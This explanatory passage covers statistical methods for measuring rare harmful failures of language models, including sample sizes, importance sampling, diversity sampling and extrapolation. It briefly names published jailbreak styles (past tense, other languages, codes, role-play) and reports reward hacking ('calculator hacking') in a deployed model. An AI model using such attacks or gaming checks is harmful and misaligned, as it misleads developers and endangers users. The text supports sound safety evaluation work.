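A group that makes up 0.1 percent of traffic has a 33 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 400 prompts. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. For a 95 percent chance of at least one case, the sample size $n$ has to be about $3/p$, where $p$ is the frequency of the group or failure. That means 3,000 prompts for the group and 30 million conversations for the failure.

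*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million queries happens about 100 times a day.

### When a test finds nothing

If a model's true failure rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

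$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the exact version to published safety suites. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, its failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.57 percent, or one in 174. The table gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate would produce no failures.

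| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so existing suites are good at detecting failures that happen once in a hundred prompts but bad at detecting much rarer ones. Finding no failures in 520 prompts raises the odds that the failure rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent by a factor of about 14. The same result raises the odds that the rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent by a factor of only 1.3.

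These numbers assume independent trials, but benchmark makers often write many prompts from one template. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ prompts carry roughly as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57 to about 2 percent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for published bounds.

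A sample with no failures also provides little evidence about small subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. Suppose a model fails on none of 400 randomly sampled prompts, four of which are about medicines. Its overall failure rate is probably below 0.75 percent, but the four prompts about medicines are too few to rule out a 50 percent failure rate on that topic.

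Developers sometimes leave out the number of trials. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a reported rate of 0 percent without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't show that there were no failures. It could mean no failures in 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 percent, or four failures in 1,000 trials, rounded down.

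### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

The rule of three requires the tester to say what counts as a failure. A developer may be more worried about kinds of failure that haven't come up yet. The Good–Turing estimator, the classic way to estimate how likely these are, counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 conversations include 30 failures that are each the only one of their kind, about 3 percent of future conversations will contain a new kind. The reasoning is that a conversation picked at random from the 1,000 contains a kind of failure missing from the other 999 only if it has one of those 30.

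A developer who keeps checking this estimate and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop when it is low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested the bound on SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the agents' failures into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one session in ten would reveal a new kind of failure.

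That is a weak guarantee for so much testing, partly because the categories were narrow. At most 1,033 sessions contained a failure, so most of the 538 kinds must have appeared only once or twice. Broader categories would let testing stop earlier, but then a "known" kind might include failures that need different fixes. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it, which seems the most useful definition for deciding whether to release a model. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to kinds of input that appear in the test sample too rarely to support a conclusion.

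### One prompt from each cluster

Diversity sampling can find some rare cases with far fewer prompts than random sampling. For example, a pool of 100,000 prompts might contain 100 critical ones, such as those describing a medical emergency. One tester draws 400 prompts at random. Another divides the pool into 400 clusters by meaning and draws one random prompt from each. The table gives the chance that each suite contains at least one critical prompt.

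| Where the critical prompts are | Random sample | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| In a cluster of their own | 33% | 100% |
| Together in a cluster of 250 | 33% | 40% |
| Together in a cluster of 1,000 | 33% | 10% |
| Spread over 100 clusters of 250, one in each | 33% | 33% |

In the random sample, every prompt has a 1 in 250 chance of selection. With one random draw per cluster, a prompt's chance is one divided by the size of its cluster, which favors prompts in clusters smaller than the average of 250. Critical prompts in a large cluster of ordinary ones are therefore harder to find than with random sampling. If the tester takes the most central prompt of each cluster instead of a random one, the chance in the third row could fall to zero, because the 900 ordinary prompts largely determine where the center is.

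A suite can also include a critical prompt without exposing a failure. If the model fails on ten of the 100 critical prompts, the suite with a separate critical cluster has only a 10 percent chance of exposing the problem, compared with 4 percent for the random sample. The larger advantage comes from reading the selected prompts. A tester who notices the medical emergency can draw 30 more prompts from its cluster, which raises the chance of seeing at least one failure to about 98 percent. A simple random sample would need more than 30,000 prompts for the same chance.

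### Rare topics, rare wording and rare outputs

Whether critical prompts form their own cluster depends largely on what makes them rare. Diversity sampling by meaning works best when their topic is rare. If only a few users ask about diving accidents, an embedding will probably place their questions close together and far from other prompts.

Rare wording within a common topic is much harder to find this way. A plea for help in slang means nearly the same thing as one in standard English, so a good embedding should place them close together, which puts the slang version in the larger cluster. Kaur cites published attacks that put a harmful request into the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play. Some of these, such as encoded text, may end up far from other prompts because the embedding model can't process them properly, but a past-tense version probably won't. Rewriting each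 selected prompt in several styles and comparing the results is more reliable. The rewritten versions aren't independent trials, so they tighten the rule-of-three bound less than the same number of independent prompts would.

Some failures are rare responses to ordinary prompts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures at every level of randomness tested, with a failure rate of about 5.5 percent even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Sampling one to three answers per prompt was not enough to rule out failures.

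Sampling more replies helps find this kind of failure, but choosing more varied prompts doesn't directly help, because the prompts that trigger it aren't unusual. When Williams and colleagues checked their deployment simulation against real traffic, they found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. A suite of 400 prompts that triggered it at that rate would have had about a 13 percent chance of showing it at least once.

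Testers are usually more likely to find a rare failure by collecting replies to many different prompts than by repeating a few. Suppose one prompt in 100 makes a model fail half the time and the rest never do. A tester who collects one reply to each of 1,000 random prompts has a 99 percent chance of seeing a failure. Collecting ten replies to each of 100 random prompts also produces 1,000 replies but gives only a 63 percent chance, because 37 percent of such suites contain no vulnerable prompt. If every prompt had the same small chance of failure, the two designs would be equally likely to find one. Repetition makes more sense when suitable prompts are scarce or when the tester wants to know how often a particular prompt fails.

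The two designs also measure different things. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Testers sampled five responses per prompt, so 1.2 percent is the share of prompts with a failure. Readers can't calculate the share of responses that failed, which is closer to what users experience.

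### Experiments that count failures

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tested whether varied inputs expose failures sooner. They ran 46 prompt templates (fixed instructions with blanks for a user's input) on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their method, adaptive random testing, draws some candidate inputs at random and runs the one that is farthest from its nearest already-tested input. This is close to k-center, but it chooses only from the random candidates, which should make it less prone to picking outliers.

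The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when failures turn up earlier. Random order scores about 50. The best adaptive version measured distance by compression, treating two texts as close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. It raised the score by 7.24 percent on average, or about 3.6 points. Distance between sentence embeddings gave no statistically significant improvement.

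| Task | Random | Compression distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions to a destination | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Completing strings of brackets | 49.8 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into categories | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| Questions about colored objects | 48.6 | 40.1 | 34.5 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |

Embeddings helped most with the encyclopedia entries, where one would expect differences in meaning to matter, and hardly at all with brackets, which have no meaning. On the last two tasks, both kinds of diversity did worse than random order. A tester would have to know in advance which differences between inputs affect the model, and Yoon and colleagues leave predicting this to future research.

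They also tried measuring distance only from inputs that the model had answered correctly, so that the program could pick inputs similar to those that had already failed. With compression distance, this found failures earlier on 32 of the 46 tasks, although the average gain was under 1 percent. The extra failures may be near copies of each other, which can help a developer see a pattern but is of little use to a tester who wants to know how many different ways the model can fail.

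Research on other neural networks has become less favorable to diversity. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined image classifiers and recommended geometric diversity, a volume measure like the determinant in a DPP. More diverse test sets tended to reveal more faults, and this association was much stronger than the one for coverage criteria, which track the parts of a network that a test set activates. But the association doesn't show that choosing tests for diversity finds more faults than choosing them at random.

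*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with 15 selection methods. The table averages the paper's 22 classification settings, which cover handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps. Each method selected 125 inputs on average.

| Method | Wrong predictions found | Clusters of failures found | Error in estimated accuracy, in points |
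|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Uncertainty | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 |
| Surprise | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 |

Choosing inputs for geometric diversity revealed no more failures, and no more kinds of failure, than choosing them at random. The most successful method chose inputs whose internal representations in the network were close to those of training examples from a different class. Computing this "surprise" score requires access to the model's internals and training data. Most of the networks were also tiny by current standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over to language models. The lack of benefit from diversity is more relevant because it agrees with the results for sentence embeddings.

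The cluster counts matter because failures often come in groups with a common cause. To check whether each cluster represented a separate fault, the researchers retrained networks on most of one cluster. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by 67 to 87 points on average, depending on the dataset, but accuracy on other clusters also rose by 16 to 32 points, so the clusters are only partly separate faults. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) instead counts pairs of true and predicted labels, such as a 7 classified as a 1, which gives 90 possible fault types for ten digits. This method is easy to reproduce but has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot's free-form answers.

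*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) found a similar pattern with 17 language models trained to classify computer code. One method divided the inputs into strata by a risk score, such as the model's confidence, and sampled randomly within each. On security vulnerabilities, it found 76 to 77 failures in 200 tests, depending on the score, about the same as a simple random sample (77), but it estimated accuracy slightly better. DeepEST, a method that searches for failures, found about 95 when guided by the model's confidence, but its accuracy estimates were off by more than 8 points, compared with 3.4 for random sampling.

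Testers find more failures by looking for signs that the model is likely to fail than by looking for variety. But a model can be confidently wrong, and a method that relies on confidence scores will miss those cases. Hybrid methods combine the two approaches. *CAFD* (2026) describes one that uses the model's output probabilities to sort inputs into suspicious, probably correct and noisy groups. It selects suspicious inputs first and noisy ones last, and also considers diversity. This should avoid wasting tests on damaged files, a common problem with k-center.

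None of these experiments provides direct evidence about rare failures, which safety teams care about most. The code classifiers failed on about 40 percent of the vulnerability tests, so random sampling already found plenty of failures. Diversity sampling could help much more when only one test in 10,000 fails and the failures belong to an unusual topic, as it does in the cluster example.

### Why a failure count is not a rate

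*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) states in its discussion of red teaming that finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. The same applies to a list of failures from a diverse suite. Suppose a model fails on 12 of the 400 prompts in the cluster example, or 3 percent of the suite. If those 12 prompts come from clusters of 50, they represent 600 prompts in the pool, and the estimated failure rate is 0.6 percent. If they come from clusters of 2,000, the estimated rate is 24 percent.

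Failure counts also depend on effort. A red team that works for two weeks will usually find more failures in the same model than one that works for two days. Kaur adds that an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100. A high success rate also doesn't make an attack a good test. If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, its success against a model is hardly evidence that the model is unsafe. Success would be much stronger evidence if the campaign worked against only 10 percent of acceptable models.

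### Severity needs its own weight

A sampling weight reflects how many requests a result stands for, not how much harm a failure would do. If $c_i$ is the harm from a failure on prompt $i$, a tester who knows the inclusion probabilities can estimate the average harm per request as

$$\hat H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in s}\frac{c_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Scores on a diverse suite still need severity weights. A plain average already gives critical prompts extra weight, but the amount depends on the clustering settings, not on how serious a medical emergency is. In the cluster example, the critical prompts make up 0.1 percent of the pool. If they form one of the 400 clusters, they get 0.25 percent of the score, so a failure on them counts 2.5 times as much as it would in a random sample. If the program splits them into four clusters, a failure counts ten times as much.

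Tests should also be larger when failures would be more severe. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur calculates that a clean result should shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100 before release. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent that strongly takes 915 independent prompts with no failures. Distinguishing 0.01 percent from 0.005 percent takes about 92,000.

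Even a very large sample that contains none of the worst failures may not be reassuring. Suppose a model invents a source in 3,000 of one million sampled conversations and never encourages a suicide. If a tester counts each invented source as one unit of harm and each encouraged suicide as 10,000, the invented sources add up to 3,000 units. By the rule of three, the sample is still compatible with three encouraged suicides per million conversations, or 30,000 units. Li and colleagues note that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if a single failure could do unlimited damage.

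## Oversampling risky cases and correcting with weights

A clean test puts an upper limit on a failure rate, but a developer deciding whether to release a model often wants an estimate of the rate itself. If a model fails with probability $p$, the standard error of a plain random sample of $n$ replies, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a relative error of 10 percent requires $n$ = 999,900 replies. About 100 of them will be failures, so nearly all the grading goes to replies with nothing wrong. Importance sampling reduces this work by drawing more often from cases where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

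### Why the correction works

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in actual use and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it. If $y(x)$ is 1 when the model fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y(x_i).$$

A case that the tester draws 50 times too often therefore counts for one fiftieth. On average, each draw contributes

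$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,y(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,y(x)=\mu,$$

which is the true failure rate. The $q(x)$ cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however strongly the tester favors risky cases.

As with the Horvitz–Thompson weights, this works only if every case that can occur in use has some chance of selection.

The best possible $q$ would draw only failures, each in proportion to its true probability. Every weight would then equal $\mu$, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this design, because it requires already knowing $\mu$, but it shows the goal, which is a sample containing many failures with nearly equal weights.

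### A classifier that misses a tenth of the failures

Suppose a developer has a log of 100 million requests, and a classifier flags one million of them as risky. The model fails on 9,000 of the flagged requests and 1,000 of the others, so the true failure rate is one in 10,000. The developer can grade only 10,000 replies and has to decide how many should be replies to flagged requests.

| Share of draws from flagged requests | Failures found, on average | Weight of an unflagged request | Relative standard error |
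|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (plain random sample) | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 23% (the best share) | 21 | 1.3 | 41% |
| 50% | 45 | 2.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 81 | 9.9 | 100% |
| 99% | 89 | 99 | 315% |

The 90 percent design finds about 80 times as many failures as a plain random sample, but its standard error is no smaller because the classifier missed a thousand failures. About one sample in a hundred contains one of these missed failures, and that failure's weight of 9.9 adds nearly ten times the true rate to the estimate.

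The other 99 samples give an estimate of around 0.9 in 10,000, which is close to the true rate, but the developer can't tell how close. If the classifier had missed 9,000 failures instead of 1,000, the true rate would be 1.8 in 10,000, and 91 percent of the samples would still contain no unflagged failure and give the same estimate.

### Large weights

Testers often summarize the effect of unequal weights with the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed:

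$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of items in the sample if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For rare failures, it makes sense to calculate it over the failures only, since the other replies add nothing to the estimate.

The 50 percent design typically finds 45 flagged failures, each with a weight of 0.02, so the effective sample size is 45. One additional failure from an unflagged request, with a weight of 1.98, reduces the effective sample size to 2.1 and raises the estimated failure rate from 0.9 to 2.9 in 10,000. About 95 percent of samples include no such failure, so their effective sample size gives no warning. A low effective sample size reliably indicates a problem, but a high one doesn't show that the sample covers every kind of failure. *Rare Event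 Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* makes the same point about weights in general.

That paper also splits the variance into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of draws that are failures, and let $D$ measure how much the mix of failures in the sample differs from the mix in use (it is a chi-square divergence, and 0 means that the two are identical). Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right].$$

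The first term is large when failures are scarce, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. With $r=0.5$ and $D=0$, 100 draws would give the same 10 percent error as a million draws with plain sampling. In the 50 percent design, about nine tenths of the variance comes from the second term, so a classifier that missed fewer failures would reduce the variance more than one that flagged fewer harmless requests.

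A simple protection against large weights is to mix in ordinary samples. If a share $\alpha$ of the draws comes from the true distribution and the rest from $q$, the weight becomes

$$\frac{p(x)}{\alpha\,p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,q(x)}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

If a tenth of the draws come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10, and every case that occurs in use can be selected. The 99 percent design has almost no such protection, so its weights reach 99.

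The developer can also cap the weights, which introduces some bias. Capping them at 5 in the 90 percent design would reduce the relative standard error from 100 to 51 percent and make the estimate 5 percent too low on average. That trade-off is worthwhile here, but the size of the bias depends on how many failures the classifier misses, which the developer doesn't know. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for sorting online content by quality, uses this approach to estimate how many bad items the system lets through. It logs each item's probability of being audited, weights the item by the inverse, caps extreme weights and reports unweighted figures as a secondary check.

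### Oversampling real traffic

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used the method daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The items are posts instead of prompts, but the sampling problem is the same. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, the chance of drawing post $j$ is proportional to

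$$C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views and $s_j$ a risk score from an existing safety model. In production, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the chance above zero even for posts with very low scores, and posts with no score yet get a substitute, such as the day's median. With $\epsilon=0.001$, a post that scores 0.9 is about 450 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular one that scores 0.001. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a companion paper, explains that most scores are low, so the sample would otherwise contain few high-scoring posts.

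A language model then judges each sampled post against the written policy. The risk score affects only the chance of selection, so a worse risk model should make the weighted estimate less precise without biasing it.

To set $\gamma$ for a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend raising it until the sample contains enough violations, while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum. In their simulations, values between 0.5 and 2 worked well, and results got much worse beyond that. Because they store the probabilities, they can also use a single daily sample to make separate estimates by country, part of the site and age of the content.

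A model developer could do the same with logged requests. Williams and colleagues propose that future deployment simulations find rare failures by skewing the sample toward misbehavior and then correcting for the bias.

#### When the grader is wrong

Importance sampling corrects for how the tester chose the cases, but not for errors in grading them. If the grader catches a share $r$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good replies, a true rate of $\theta$ becomes

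$$\theta_{\text{measured}}=r\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

When failures are rare, the grader's false alarms make up most of the estimated failure rate. If the grader in the 50 percent design catches every failure but wrongly marks one good reply in a thousand as a failure, five of the 5,000 unflagged requests will produce false alarms. Each has a weight of 1.98, so the estimated rate will be about 11 in 10,000 instead of the true 1 in 10,000.

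A tester who knows $r$ and $f$ can solve the equation for $\theta$, but needs a very precise value of $f$. An error of 0.02 percentage points in $f$ would change the answer by 2 in 10,000, twice the true rate. It is probably easier to have people reread the 55 or so replies that the grader marked as failures. Dobi and colleagues do something similar when their estimate moves unexpectedly. They send the violations that influence it most to experts.

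### Rare prompts and rare replies

Everything so far oversamples prompts. A tester can also keep the prompt fixed and oversample the model's harmful replies to it. The weights for the two multiply. If $x$ is a prompt and $a$ a reply, the full weight is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\times\frac{p(a\mid x)}{q(a\mid x)}.$$

Estimating the first fraction requires knowing how people use the model, but the second can be estimated from the model alone, because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could write. Most recent research is on the second fraction, and its results describe particular prompts rather than the failure rate in use.

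Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, 1.6 percent of the replies were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent.

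To estimate the probability of a harmful reply with less computation, they sample from an altered version of the model that is more likely to misbehave. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered version differs too much from the original, the weights become very uneven, so they use a tenth of the requests to search for the version expected to give the most stable estimates.

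The method estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Its estimates generally match those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. At a rate of one in 10,000, however, the plain estimate is itself very rough, because 10,000 samples contain one failure on average. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the plain sample contained no failures. At this rate, 37 percent of requests would drop out by chance, and the plain estimates for the rest would average 1.6 in 10,000. The results therefore support using the method to find the right order of magnitude, but not to replace the million plain samples needed for a 10 percent error at this rate.

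Angell and colleagues also mix the original model into the altered one, but they do this at each token (a word or piece of a word) as the reply is written. This gives every possible reply some chance of appearing, but it limits the weights much less than mixing whole replies does. The limit of $1/\alpha$ applies to each token's ratio, and a reply's weight is the product of these ratios. With $\alpha=0.5$, the weight of a ten-token reply could in principle reach 1,024.

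#### One prompt says little about the next

When another model rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective, the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The first estimate used 1,000 samples and may be that low only because the altered model never wrote the most likely kinds of harmful reply. A precise estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably indicate the risk from the topic, so a developer still needs a sample of the ways people actually ask about it.

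The method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on the judge that decides which replies are harmful. The experiments used single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Sampling more from promising beginnings

Weighted ensemble sampling increases the number of failures in the sample without altering the model. Physicists developed it to simulate rare events such as two proteins binding. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapt it to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

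1. The program starts many replies to one prompt, all with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. The original model writes the next few tokens of each.
3. The program groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in a failure.
4. Within each group, it copies some replies and drops others at random, so that every group has about the same number. It divides the group's total weight equally among them.
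5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then adds up the weights of the failures.

Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished replies look worrying. After step 4, there are 50 worrying replies with a weight of 0.0004 each and 50 ordinary ones with a weight of 0.0196 each. If 5 of the worrying replies and none of the others end in failure, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 percent. Since each group keeps its total weight and the copying is random, the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, though it will be less precise.

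The researchers tested this on a very small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, they used more than a million plain samples to estimate the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 in 100,000. They then ran several methods 40 times each, with 14,336 samples per run. The last row is calculated from the true rate.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero |
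|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble (lowest spread) | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% |
| Altered model, as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 11% |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

Liu, Didier and colleagues emphasize that the weighted ensemble's average was closest to the true rate, but the runs varied so much that the averages in the table are too uncertain to rank the methods by accuracy. The spread between runs is more informative. It shows that the weighted ensemble was about as precise as a plain sample twice the size, while the altered model did worse than plain sampling on this prompt. Both nearly always gave an estimate above zero, which plain sampling rarely would, but a single run of any of the three methods could easily be wrong by more than the true rate.

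The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The weighted ensemble's old samples gave estimates between 28.5 and 33.0. The altered model's samples had been accurate for the original definition, but now gave 12.1, which is 58 percent too low. The altered model had specialized in the original failures and seldom wrote the milder ones that now also counted. A developer who expects to revise its safety policy should prefer samples from the original model, or at least mix some in.

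### Estimates that collapse to zero

An estimate of zero is especially dangerous in safety testing, because a developer may take it as good news. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined how often estimates come out as zero when a program oversamples prompts. They gave very small models random inputs and estimated the probability of a simple event, that the model's top choice for the next token is a particular token. Earlier researchers had run each model on about four billion inputs, so the true probabilities were known down to about one in a billion.

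Importance sampling over prompts often returned zero for the rarest events, because the search found no prompt that triggered them. The estimates are unbiased in theory, but the estimate from a single run can still be far off. Two other methods use the model's internal representations of the prompts. One avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The other, which Parulekar and Liu introduced, was less biased but varied more from one event to the next.

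Which was better depended on the cost of an underestimate. One common measure of error, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

$$\frac{q}{\hat q}-\ln\frac{q}{\hat q}-1$$

for a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat q$. A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4, while an estimate of zero costs infinitely much. By this measure, the method that overestimates did better. When errors in both directions cost the same, the new method did better or about as well. For a release decision about a catastrophic failure, a tendency to overestimate seems the safer fault.

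*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reaches similarly rare events in replies by training the altered model. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95 percent of runs with 128 samples from the trained model gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. Most of the tested events, such as the appearance of a certain token, were simple enough to check independently. Harmful behavior can take many more forms, so an altered model can more easily miss some of them.

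A distribution of prompts can be known without being realistic. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from an artificial distribution and estimate how often a model responds with, for example, an extremely long reply. Their method sets increasingly severe thresholds, estimates the probability of passing each one given that the reply passed the one before, and multiplies these probabilities. If a tenth of replies pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the probability of passing four is one in 10,000. The method needs only the replies, so it works on models whose weights are private. But the results changed substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results should not be read as estimates of how common the behavior is in use.

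### Extrapolating from a small sample

Another approach is to measure moderately rare failures and extrapolate to rarer ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, takes the probability that each prompt in a small sample produces a harmful reply and forecasts the highest such probability in a much larger sample.

Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of harm that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$ for the riskiest prompts, which extreme value theory gives some reason to expect. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2 percent, for 10,000 prompts and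 $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7 percent, for 100,000, both far above the one-in-10,000 chance for the riskiest prompt in the sample of 1,000.

In tests with requests for dangerous information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts were too low 72 percent of the time. Forecasting too high is better than forecasting too low, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin for a release decision.

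The method fits its line to only the ten riskiest prompts, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast considerably. It also assumes that the small sample comes from the same distribution as the later requests. A targeted suite would break that assumption unless the tester corrected for it. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword, because measuring all harmful replies would have taken too many samples. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates for each prompt instead. They forecast the worst cases among unseen rewrites quite accurately, but they split the rewrites at random, so the sample they forecast from usually included other versions of the same requests.

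Evaluators can weight and extrapolate from the same samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collects one batch from a model altered to fail more often, such as 1,024 replies with 124 failures. It extrapolates the failure rate back to the original model along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then compares the result with the importance-weighted estimate. The extrapolation is wrong if the true relationship is not a straight line on that scale, and the weighted estimate can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement is only moderately reassuring because both rely on the same failures.

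### One suite with two parts

A developer doesn't have to choose between a representative suite and a targeted one. Returning to the log of 100 million requests, suppose the suite has a random part with 5,000 requests from the whole log and a targeted part with 5,000 from the million flagged ones. Let $N$ be the size of the log, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the sizes of the two parts, and $q_i$ the chance that one targeted draw selects request $i$. The combined estimate is

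$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i}{n_A/N+n_B\,q_i}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of times request $i$ appears in the whole suite. It is 0.00505 for a flagged request, which counts as 198 requests, and 0.00005 for an unflagged one, which counts as 20,000. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Calculation | Average result, per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Plain average over the whole suite | 45.5 |
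| Targeted part alone | 90 |
| Random part alone | 1, but 61% of samples give 0 |
| Each part weighted separately, then added | 1.9 |
| Combined weights | 1 |

The plain average is 45 times too high. Adding the weighted results from the two parts is a less obvious mistake, which counts the flagged failures twice. A flagged request needs the same weight whichever part it came from, so the developer has to record its chance of selection under both rules. With the combined weights, the relative standard error is 47 percent, compared with 141 percent for the random part alone. The targeted part also gives the developer about 45 failures to study.

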